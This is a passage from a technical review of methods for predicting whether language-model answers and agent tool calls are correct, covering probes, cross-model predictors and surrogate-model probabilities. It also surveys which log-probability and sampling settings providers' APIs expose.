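| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
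| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. A model that has learned the right answer can recognize another model's wrong one, and Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage when given responses to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

They emphasize accuracy in the question-only test, where Llama correctly predicted whether its own answers were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, because predicting that every Llama answer was right would also score about 78%. The AUROCs are more informative, averaging 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction with the question alone. With the response included, the averages were 0.813 and 0.830. Any advantage from self-prediction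 was small, and it disappeared once the outsider could read the answer.

They also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on the other models' answers (0.819 to 0.844). One likely reason is that a model that has learned something false will give the wrong answer and then judge it correct.

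### Generalized Correctness Models

If a model has no special advantage in predicting its own correctness, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model (GCM), by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model contributed about 10,000 training examples. Each example contains a question, the name of the model that answered it, the full response, a prompt asking whether the response is correct, and the right verdict, "yes" or "no". The GCM's score for a new answer is the probability it gives to "yes".

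The table compares the GCM's AUROC on MMLU with that of other predictors.

| Model predicted | Other predictor | Other predictor's AUROC | GCM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on its own record | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own P(True), no fine-tuning | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True), no fine-tuning | 0.643 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own P(True), no fine-tuning | 0.861 | 0.877 |

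The GCM's training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. It still did as well on Qwen3-32B as a predictor fine-tuned on that model's record, and it did better on Phi-3-mini than a predictor fine-tuned on Phi-3-mini's record.

These results show that an outsider can predict correctness well, but they don't rule out privileged knowledge. In the first row, both predictors are fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, so the comparison measures the value of seven more models' records. In the other rows, unlike P(True), the GCM has the benefit of graded answers. The experiment with Llama and Qwen is a fairer test because both predictors had the same training.

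The GCM seems to rely more on general knowledge than on a profile of each model. In a version that read only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, the GCM ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.895. Its calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023, but rescaling its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

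An evaluator with text-only access can use this method. It requires the target model's responses, a labelled history of right and wrong answers, and an open model to fine-tune, but not the target's log-probabilities or activations. Xiao and colleagues tested the GCM only on open-weight models, so applying their results to closed models is an extrapolation, though the method doesn't use the target's weights.

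### Where two models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that tests on ordinary question sets can hide privileged knowledge. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using activations at the question's last token. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. All the probes were trained on the same record of the target's right and wrong answers.

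On the full test sets, probes using another model's activations predicted whether a model's answers were correct as well as probes using its own. This held for all three models in mathematics and for two of them on factual questions. Gemma's own activations kept a small advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best for predicting whether the other models were correct, so the advantage may come from Gemma representing questions better in general.

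However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside probe can succeed on those questions by predicting whether its own model will be right. This can hide a gap, as in an invented example with 100 questions where model A is the target and model B is the outsider.

| Outcome | Questions | Correct calls, probe on A | Correct calls, probe on B |
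|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 45 | 46 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| Only A right | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Only B right | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 81 |

The two probes are equally accurate overall, but on the 20 questions where the models disagree, the probe on A makes 12 correct predictions and the probe on B makes 10, which is no better than guessing. The probe on B makes up the difference by doing slightly better on the other 80 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted B's correctness, and used nothing specific to A, would still make 80 correct predictions out of 100.

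Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the trained probes and tested them only on questions where the two models disagreed. The target's own probe now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

That 5% is not a difference in AUROC. It measures how much of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score the target's own probe covers:

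(A_own − A_outside) / (1 − A_outside)

When the test added Qwen3-32B as another outsider, the nine gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and seven were statistically significant. At the best layer, the gains ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Gemma's layer-averaged gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA was 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's AUROC to a perfect 1.0. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, so even Gemma's own activations barely separated right from wrong answers on these questions.

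The test may also exaggerate the gap. An outside probe learns to use signs that its own model will succeed, because on the full set these usually mean the target will succeed too. On the disagreement questions, the target always fails when the outside model succeeds, so relying on these signs lowers the probe's accuracy. Ashuach and colleagues show that the target's activations contain information that the outside model's don't, but the gain in practice depends on how often the models disagree.

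The difference between facts and mathematics may arise because models learn different facts, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones another model failed to learn. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on its structure, which every model can read. The results by layer fit this account. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers, appeared about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and generally grew after that, as one would expect if the model was retrieving a fact. On MATH, which contains competition problems, it stayed near zero throughout. Outside probes usually did better on GSM1K, which contains grade-school problems, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions.

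Much of the signal on factual questions seems to come from how familiar the people, places and things in them are. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual datasets.

### Two answers to the same question

Activations from the model's reasoning could contain information that isn't available at the end of the question. Jan Kirin tests this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Kirin had already found that hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness well on logic questions, and repeated the test on 1,164 harder ones to check whether difficulty explained the result.

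| Inputs to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Log-probabilities, question features and hidden states | 0.734 |

The question features are six simple facts, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. With these in the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.153 to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Question features therefore predicted much of what the probe predicted. However, one of the six is which option is correct, which an evaluator wouldn't know for a new question. Kirin also changed how the combined predictor merged its inputs, and doesn't claim to know what share of the signal reflects question difficulty.

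Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. Among 73 such pairs that Kirin kept out of training, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for log-probabilities and question features. The probe was therefore also detecting something about the particular attempt.

That information may also have been available from the text, though. A word-frequency classifier that used only the text of the question and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned text classifier ranked 72% correctly. The probe may have detected signs that the model was about to settle on an answer too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs with that pattern correctly, compared with 52% of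 the rest. It is also unclear whether the result holds for other tasks and models. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

### What the logits already contain

Information can also be missing from a model's text but present in its log-probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had been edited to make them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid from invalid conclusions.

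A linear probe on the smaller model's hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without any training. "Yes" always had the higher logit, but usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the probe reached 0.989 and the logit difference 0.980, so an evaluator who could see both tokens' log-probabilities would have nearly all the information the probe found.

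Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, while hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize in the text. Stronger models write fewer fragments, so simple text features would probably be less useful for predicting whether their answers are correct.

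### Activations at the answer

*Masked by Consensus* leaves open how much privileged knowledge a model's activations contain after it has answered. Its probes read the question's last token, whereas the BEATRICE experiments suggest that the relevant information is in the answer tokens. Most of the models Ashuach and colleagues tested also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

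But an outsider can also read the answer, which may help it as much as it helps a probe on the original model. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, seeing Llama's response raised Qwen's AUROC for predicting Llama's correctness by 0.122, and Llama's own by only 0.041. The original model computes its activations from the text using its weights, so an outsider with the full text lacks only those weights. The outsider may also have learned facts that the original model didn't.

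Studies of hallucinations in longer responses also suggest that outsiders can detect them well. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy. Probes trained on one model also reliably detected invented details in text written by other models. Much of what they learned was therefore not specific to the model that wrote the text.

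In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucinated passage, using the hidden states of either the model that wrote the text or another model that read it. Classifiers using the second model's hidden states did as well or better, even in some cases where that model was the smaller of the two. But the models that wrote the text had only 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and the test set for the largest contained just 57 of these first tokens.

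*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the outside approach to text from several models, including two closed ones. It doesn't compare the results with probes on the hidden states of the models that wrote the text, so it can't show how much accuracy the approach loses. Most of its evidence comes from RAGTruth, which measures faithfulness to source passages, not correctness.

None of these experiments compares a frontier model's own activations at the answer with an equally capable outside model reading the same text. The gap between the two may be larger for frontier models than for small ones, for two reasons. An evaluator may have no open model strong enough to recognize a frontier model's errors, in which case the advantage that Qwen had over Llama would be reversed. Many providers also show only a summary of the reasoning trace, while the activations at the answer depend on all of it. A provider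 could measure the gap by training a probe on its own model's activations and a predictor on a second model of similar strength, using the same labelled answers for both. Giving the second model the full trace in one test and only the summary in another would separate the value of the activations from the value of the hidden text.

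## Borrowing probabilities from a second, open model

An evaluator who can't see a closed model's probabilities can use another model's instead. Researchers call this second model a surrogate. It must provide log-probabilities, and an open-weight model does. The procedure has four steps:

1. The closed model answers the question, and the evaluator keeps the text.
2. The evaluator gives the surrogate the question and, in most versions, the closed model's answer.
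3. The surrogate runs over this text and computes a probability for each token.
4. The evaluator turns these probabilities into a score for the closed model's answer.

The third step is quick because the surrogate processes existing text and generates at most a token or two. Zhao and colleagues measured median times of 123 to 159 milliseconds per score with a 14-billion-parameter surrogate on one GPU.

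### Whose answer the surrogate scores

Suppose the closed model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and the surrogate gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.26. One version of the method uses the surrogate's confidence in its own answer as the score, which here is 0.70. The score would be the same if the closed model had answered "Canberra", because this version doesn't use the closed model's answer. It measures how easy the question is for the surrogate, so it works to the extent that the same questions are hard for different models.

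The other version uses the surrogate's probability for the closed model's answer, which is 0.26. It can catch a mistake on an easy question, but it also gives a low score to a correct answer when the surrogate lacks the relevant knowledge.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested the second version on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The score is the answer's perplexity under the second model, which is higher when that model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. On MMLU, this score predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. The second model can give a low probability to a wrong answer that the first model gives confidently.

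The surrogate was not always better. When Llama-3-8B answered TriviaQA questions, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for the perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B. But an evaluator of a closed model can't get that model's own perplexity, so the surrogate can still be useful even when it performs worse.

### Llama 2 as a surrogate for GPT-4

Shrivastava and colleagues introduced surrogate confidence in 2023, using the surrogate's confidence in its own answer. They took GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets and scored each one by the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to whichever option Llama 2 itself chose. They also mixed the two models' scores:

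(1 − α) · GPT-4's stated confidence + α · Llama 2's probability

| Score for GPT-4's answers | Area under accuracy-coverage curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
| Mixture, α = 0.4 | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Stated confidence with agreement over five replies | 82.8% | 0.719 |
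| The same, mixed with Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 |

Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. If A(c) is the accuracy on the share c of answers with the highest scores, the area is the average of A(c) as c goes from 0 to 1. Random scores give an area equal to the model's accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. Even a perfect ranking can't reach 100%, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. For a model with accuracy a, the maximum area is a(1 − ln a), which averages about 95% over GPT-4's 12 accuracies. The range of AUROC, by contrast, doesn't depend on accuracy.

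The area also gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. With ten answers, five of them right, swapping a wrong answer in first place with a right one in second raises the area by 0.10. The same swap between ninth and tenth place raises it by only 0.011. AUROC rises by 0.04 both times, because each swap corrects one of the 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Llama 2's probability alone had a hardly better AUROC than GPT-4's stated confidence. It helped mainly by separating answers that had the same stated confidence. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across the 12 datasets, while Llama 2 produced 1,456 different probabilities. Setting α to 0.001, so that Llama 2 did little more than break ties, gave most of the mixture's benefit.

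### Four scores for a tool call

Zhao and colleagues mostly use the second version, in which the surrogate scores the closed model's output. Their surrogate reads the conversation, the descriptions of the available tools and the agent's proposed action. They derive four scores from the surrogate's probabilities.

Suppose a user writes, "Book a table for four at Luigi's tonight at 7." The agent calls `book_table` but sets the party size to 2. The surrogate assigns these probabilities to the values in the call, first with the user's request in the prompt and then without it.

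| Value | With the request | Without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Luigi's" | 0.95 | 0.001 | +6.86 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 |
| "19:00" | 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.10 |

The likelihood of the argument values uses only the first column of probabilities. Its length-normalized form is (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.90)^(1/3), or 0.35.

The request contrast uses both columns:

log P(action | full context) − log P(action | request withheld)

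The party size has a contrast of −2.30, so the request makes the value 2 less likely. The lowest contrast reveals this mistake, which would be hidden by the average of the three contrasts, +1.88. If the user hadn't mentioned a party size, 2 might have had a probability of 0.50 with or without the request. The contrast would then be 0, a sign that the agent had guessed.

The yes/no verdict is P(True) with the surrogate as the judge. If the surrogate assigns "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" 0.56, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30.

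The last score compares the chosen function with similar ones, such as `cancel_table`. It misses the error here because the agent chose the right function, `book_table`, which would score much higher than the alternatives.

### Results on agents' actions

The table shows AUROCs for one closed model's actions, with Qwen3-32B as the surrogate. Three of the datasets come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), including two built around missing parameters and missing functions. NESTFUL contains nested calls, in which one call uses the output of another.

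| Dataset | Verdict | Argument likelihood | Request contrast | Choice among tools | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 0.894 | – | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL v3 | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | – | 0.636 |
| NESTFUL | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | – | 0.620 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | – | 0.528 |
| BFCL, missing function | 0.592 | – | – | 0.681 | 0.624 |
| xLAM | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | – | 0.710 |

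The best score depends on where the error is. On NESTFUL, argument likelihood had a correlation of up to 0.41 with the accuracy of individual argument values, compared with 0.02 for the verdict. An evaluator who doesn't know which errors to expect can average the ranks from the verdict and the argument likelihood. This average came within 0.019 of the best score in each of six settings, whereas always using just one of the two could fall short of it by up to 0.18.

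Averaging requires some labelled examples, though, because a higher argument likelihood sometimes indicates a wrong call. A generic or default value can be more likely than the unusual value the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but they used held-out labelled calls to determine, for each kind of task, whether higher likelihood indicated a correct or an incorrect call.

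The surrogate's verdict had its largest advantage over the agent's stated confidence on hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.598. This test had only 139 solutions, and the surrogate was a large open-weight model instead of Qwen3-32B. The result shows that a strong open model can judge a closed model's code, but it doesn't show that a small one can.

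Pooling 2,439 actions from five datasets gave a much smaller benefit. Qwen3-32B's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.043. There were also several ties:

- On AppWorld, a second closed model's stated confidence scored 0.914 and the verdict 0.919.
- On BFCL, the verdict did no better than stated confidence for three open-weight agents.
- On BIRD, a set of database questions, stated confidence scored 0.715. The verdict scored 0.733 with the large surrogate and 0.685 with Qwen3-32B.

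However, the request contrast beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28 for the same three open-weight agents on xLAM. It also beat resampling agreement by 0.14 to 0.19 on the two closed models, which nearly always repeated the same call when resampled.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the scores to an agent as it worked. Its success rate on shell-command tasks rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, compared with 44.0% with random numbers instead of scores. On AppWorld the rate rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%. Code that fails on AppWorld usually produces an error message, which already alerts the agent to the failure. The surrogate's score was more useful for shell commands, which can return a plausible but wrong result.

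The method failed on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The typical error there is an omission, such as never issuing a refund, and an evaluator can't score a call that the agent didn't make. As *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, tau2-bench also has no labels for individual turns, so only predictions about whole conversations can be tested. However, the surrogate's ranking of 149 whole conversations had an AUROC of 0.679.

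### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (*Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, 2026) report much worse results for surrogate probabilities. They collected 2,094 runs by agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and the open-weight MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions). They scored each run by the length-normalized probability that their surrogate, Qwen-3.8 27B, assigned to the agent's final action.

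They compared this with their own method, which has a model judge the run in four stages:

1. It breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, all of which must be true.
2. It attaches evidence from the run to each claim.
3. It states a confidence in each of the smallest claims.
4. The method multiplies these confidences to get a score for the run.

In one office task, the model gave confidences of 0.93 to 0.96 to the claims about the main objective. Their product was 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy lowered it to 0.58. In another task, the evidence included an agent's mistake but not its later correction, so one claim got a confidence of 0.10. The whole run got 0.08 even though it succeeded.

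The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three agents. All three methods use Qwen-3.8 27B.

| Score | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of final action | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence in the run | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The final action's probability was close to chance on two of the three benchmarks. King and colleagues also tried the first action's probability, the average over all actions and the lowest value, with and without length normalization. All these variants had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.62.

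But on SWE-Bench Verified, the final action's probability had a calibration error of 0.10, nearly as low as the graph's 0.09, because its scores clustered around 0.69, close to the agents' 73% success rate.

The graph's main advantage was also in calibration. On SWE-Bench Verified, it ranked runs less well than simply asking the same model how confident it was.

### Single actions and whole runs

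Zhao and colleagues mostly scored single actions, while King and colleagues scored whole runs. This accounts for part of the difference, because a run's success depends on more than how likely each step is to be right. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each right with probability 0.95. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the run succeeds 36% of the time. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, it succeeds 60% of the time. Even perfect scores for each step would not determine which figure is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that calibration at each step does not necessarily imply calibration over a run.

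Zhao and colleagues found this problem in their own data. When they combined the surrogate's step scores into one score per AppWorld task, the average had an AUROC of 0.39 and the minimum had 0.47. The length of the run alone had an AUROC of 0.61.

Even the acting model's own probabilities can fail to predict whether a whole run succeeds. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on BFCL and tau2-bench. On BFCL, scores based on token entropy reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, the sequence probability of Qwen3.5-9B's actions had an AUROC of 0.23 for the first action and 0.73 for the average over all actions. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301 for sequence probability on the airline and retail tasks. Reversing the score would turn 0.205 into 0.795, so values this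 far below 0.5 do contain information, but an evaluator needs labelled runs to know when to reverse it. Since a model's own probabilities can also perform this badly, using a surrogate's instead can't be the only cause of the poor results in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*.

The two studies also used the surrogate's probabilities differently. King and colleagues tested only the likelihood of actions, not a yes/no verdict on the run or a request contrast. An agent's final action is often a closing message, and its wording may be equally predictable whether or not the work succeeded.

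A verdict might have done better. Bouchard and Chauhan had models judge their own finished runs, using either the probability of "True" or a stated confidence, and these were the strongest low-cost scores in most settings. The surrogate's 0.679 on tau2-bench also came from ranking whole conversations. The verdict's 0.894 on AppWorld may also be for whole runs, because Zhao and colleagues call it a per-call score in one place and refer to trajectory correctness in another.

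The likelihood of actions seems a poor guide to whether a run succeeded, but surrogates may still be able to judge whole runs in other ways. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to test both the verdict and the likelihood on single actions and on complete runs, using the same surrogate and the same runs.

### What a surrogate cannot know

A surrogate's probabilities depend on its own training and on the text in its prompt. If the closed model's provider hides the reasoning, the surrogate has to score an action without the reasoning that led to it. King and colleagues had to leave this reasoning out of the surrogate's prompt for many proprietary models. When they tested two other agent programs, Codex and Claude Code, they dropped the surrogate because using it would have meant reconstructing the exact context at every step.

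The prompt may also lack the evidence needed to tell whether an action is correct. A surrogate can check whether a refund call contains the order number the customer gave, but not whether the customer gave the right number. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that someone could judge by reading them.

Errors that both models share are another blind spot, and using a surrogate from a different developer doesn't remove it.

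A surrogate's confidence may also differ from the closed model's even when the two models give the same answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared eleven models from four families on classification tasks. It measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the possible answers, and how much each part of the input affected that difference. Models often agreed on the answer but relied on different parts of the input. Part of the similarity in their log-probabilities came from agreeing on the answer rather than from closely matched confidence. A surrogate can therefore predict errors without reproducing the probabilities that the provider withholds.

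### When the closed model pulls ahead

In the 2023 results, the surrogate was less useful for more accurate models. Llama 2 70B, the surrogate, answered 58.8% of the questions correctly. Its probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.708 for GPT-3.5 (58.1% accuracy), 0.671 for Claude-v1.3 (65.5%) and 0.657 for GPT-4 (73.5%). On TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 was largest, the surrogate's AUROC was about 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence. These are only three models, but Shrivastava and colleagues also found that surrogates tended to work better when they got the same questions right as the model under test. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with that of Llama 2 70B and 0.19 with that of the 13-billion-parameter version.

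When a surrogate scores the answers of a more capable closed model, it rejects some right answers because it is the weaker model. Suppose the closed model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the surrogate accepts 600 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. It rejects the other 380 answers, of which 80, or 21%, are wrong. If accept and reject are the only scores, the AUROC is 0.73. Now suppose a new version of the closed model gets 950 right. The surrogate still accepts 600 right answers, and it accepts 15 of the 50 wrong ones because the remaining errors are harder to spot. It now rejects 385 answers, of which only 35, or 9%, are wrong, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

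How quickly this happens depends on what the surrogate has to do. Checking whether a call contains the values in a request takes little knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues found that argument likelihood from a 14-billion-parameter model was always within 0.015 of that from the 32-billion-parameter version. The verdict depended more on ability. The larger model did significantly better in six of nine comparisons, and on the missing-function calls it scored 0.629 to the smaller model's 0.509. Limited ability may also explain why Gorbett and Jana found yes/no questions much less useful than perplexity, since their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

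Gorbett and Jana found no relationship on MMLU between the surrogate's AUROC and how much more accurate it was than the answering model. But the surrogate was the more accurate model in every pair in their table of selected results, so those pairs can't show what happens when the surrogate is much less accurate. The hard-code result can't show this either, because it used a large open-weight surrogate. None of these studies tests a fixed surrogate against successive generations of a closed model.

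An evaluator can also train the surrogate, as Xiao and colleagues did for their Generalized Correctness Model. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on responses from seven language models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same models and worked on thirteen others. A version with 0.8 billion parameters matched the largest one. Such a small model is unlikely to be able to answer most of the questions, so it has probably learned which questions are hard and what wrong answers tend to look like.

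## What providers expose, and why they withhold the rest

An evaluator needs a surrogate model only because the provider withholds the probabilities that its own model computes for every token. OpenAI returns these probabilities for some models but not for others, and the rules have changed several times since 2023.

### Provider access in November 2026

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). The table shows what OpenAI's documentation from October and November establishes about its current models. "Unconfirmed" means no official documentation supports either answer.

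| | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning can be turned off | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Log-probabilities with reasoning on | Unconfirmed | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Log-probabilities with reasoning off | Unconfirmed | Not applicable | Implied | Unconfirmed |
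| Alternatives per token | Unconfirmed | None | Up to 20 in general, unconfirmed for these models | Unconfirmed |
| Echo scoring | No option documented | No option documented | No option documented | Unconfirmed |
| Choice of temperature | Unconfirmed | No | Implied with reasoning off | Unconfirmed |
| Visible reasoning | Unconfirmed | Optional summary | Optional summary | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. The other three models can answer without reasoning. The guide implies that they then accept both settings, but it doesn't confirm this for each model.

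The limit of 20 alternatives comes from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, where the company also warns that support varies by model. This interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates. The older Completions interface had an echo option, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model doesn't work with it. The reference page's sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra contains no log-probabilities, but the sample request didn't ask for any, so the example doesn't show whether the model can return them.

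User reports about older models don't establish what the other providers' current models expose. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and received an error message that the model didn't support them. Google's software library had a setting for requesting them, so some models may have accepted it, but neither the error nor the setting is evidence about Gemini 4. The API matters less for DeepSeek's and Mistral's open-weight models, because an evaluator with enough hardware can have full access.

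### Sampling under the new limits

Resampling matters more when log-probabilities are unavailable, but OpenAI has restricted that too. An evaluator can't set GPT-6 Astra's temperature to 0 to get its most likely answer, as BSDetector does in its first call, or raise it when the replies hardly vary. If the temperature is fixed at 1, an evaluator can still estimate the model's own probabilities by counting replies. One user's error message, quoted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gave 1 as the only permitted value for GPT-5 nano.

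Top-p sampling could also distort the counts. It lets a model choose from only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total at least p. A user on OpenAI's forum claimed that OpenAI had fixed p at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models, but the company hasn't confirmed this. If the claim is true, any token with a probability of at least 0.98 would appear every time. An evaluator then couldn't distinguish 0.98 from 0.9999 even with a million samples, and heavily post-trained models often give probabilities in this range.

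OpenAI's newer models also reject the `n` setting, which let customers get several replies from one request, so the evaluator has to send the prompt again for each reply. For a reasoning model, the replies cost far more than the repeated prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, ten extra replies of 5,000 tokens each cost $2 per question.

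### OpenAI's log-probability support since 2023

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since then.

This restriction began to affect customers who had been using ordinary chat models when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. The user who started the thread had used log-probabilities to judge how reliable answers based on retrieved documents were, but had to remove the setting after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

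According to users, requesting log-probabilities from GPT-5 models returns an error that they "are not supported with reasoning models". That can't be the whole rule, because a user who tried each setting on `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a version that didn't reason, found that it accepted a temperature but not a request for log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities then became available again without an announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a new default setting that turned reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported in early 2026 that this model and several successors returned log-probabilities with reasoning off. One user tested how many alternatives each model would return.

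| Model | Log-probability of the chosen token | Two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned | Returned, tested up to five |
| GPT-5.2 | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Returned | Server error |
| GPT-5.4 | Returned | Server error |

These are user reports, and the behavior changed while people were testing it. According to a later post in the thread, GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The failures were general server errors rather than explicit rejections of the request, so they look more like a fault than a policy.

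In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports a related problem with structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format. GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for nine tokens of an ordinary reply but none for a structured one, while the older GPT-4.1 returned them for both. The user wanted confidence scores for classification labels, which structured outputs are commonly used to produce. An evaluator could work around the problem by asking for the label as plain text.

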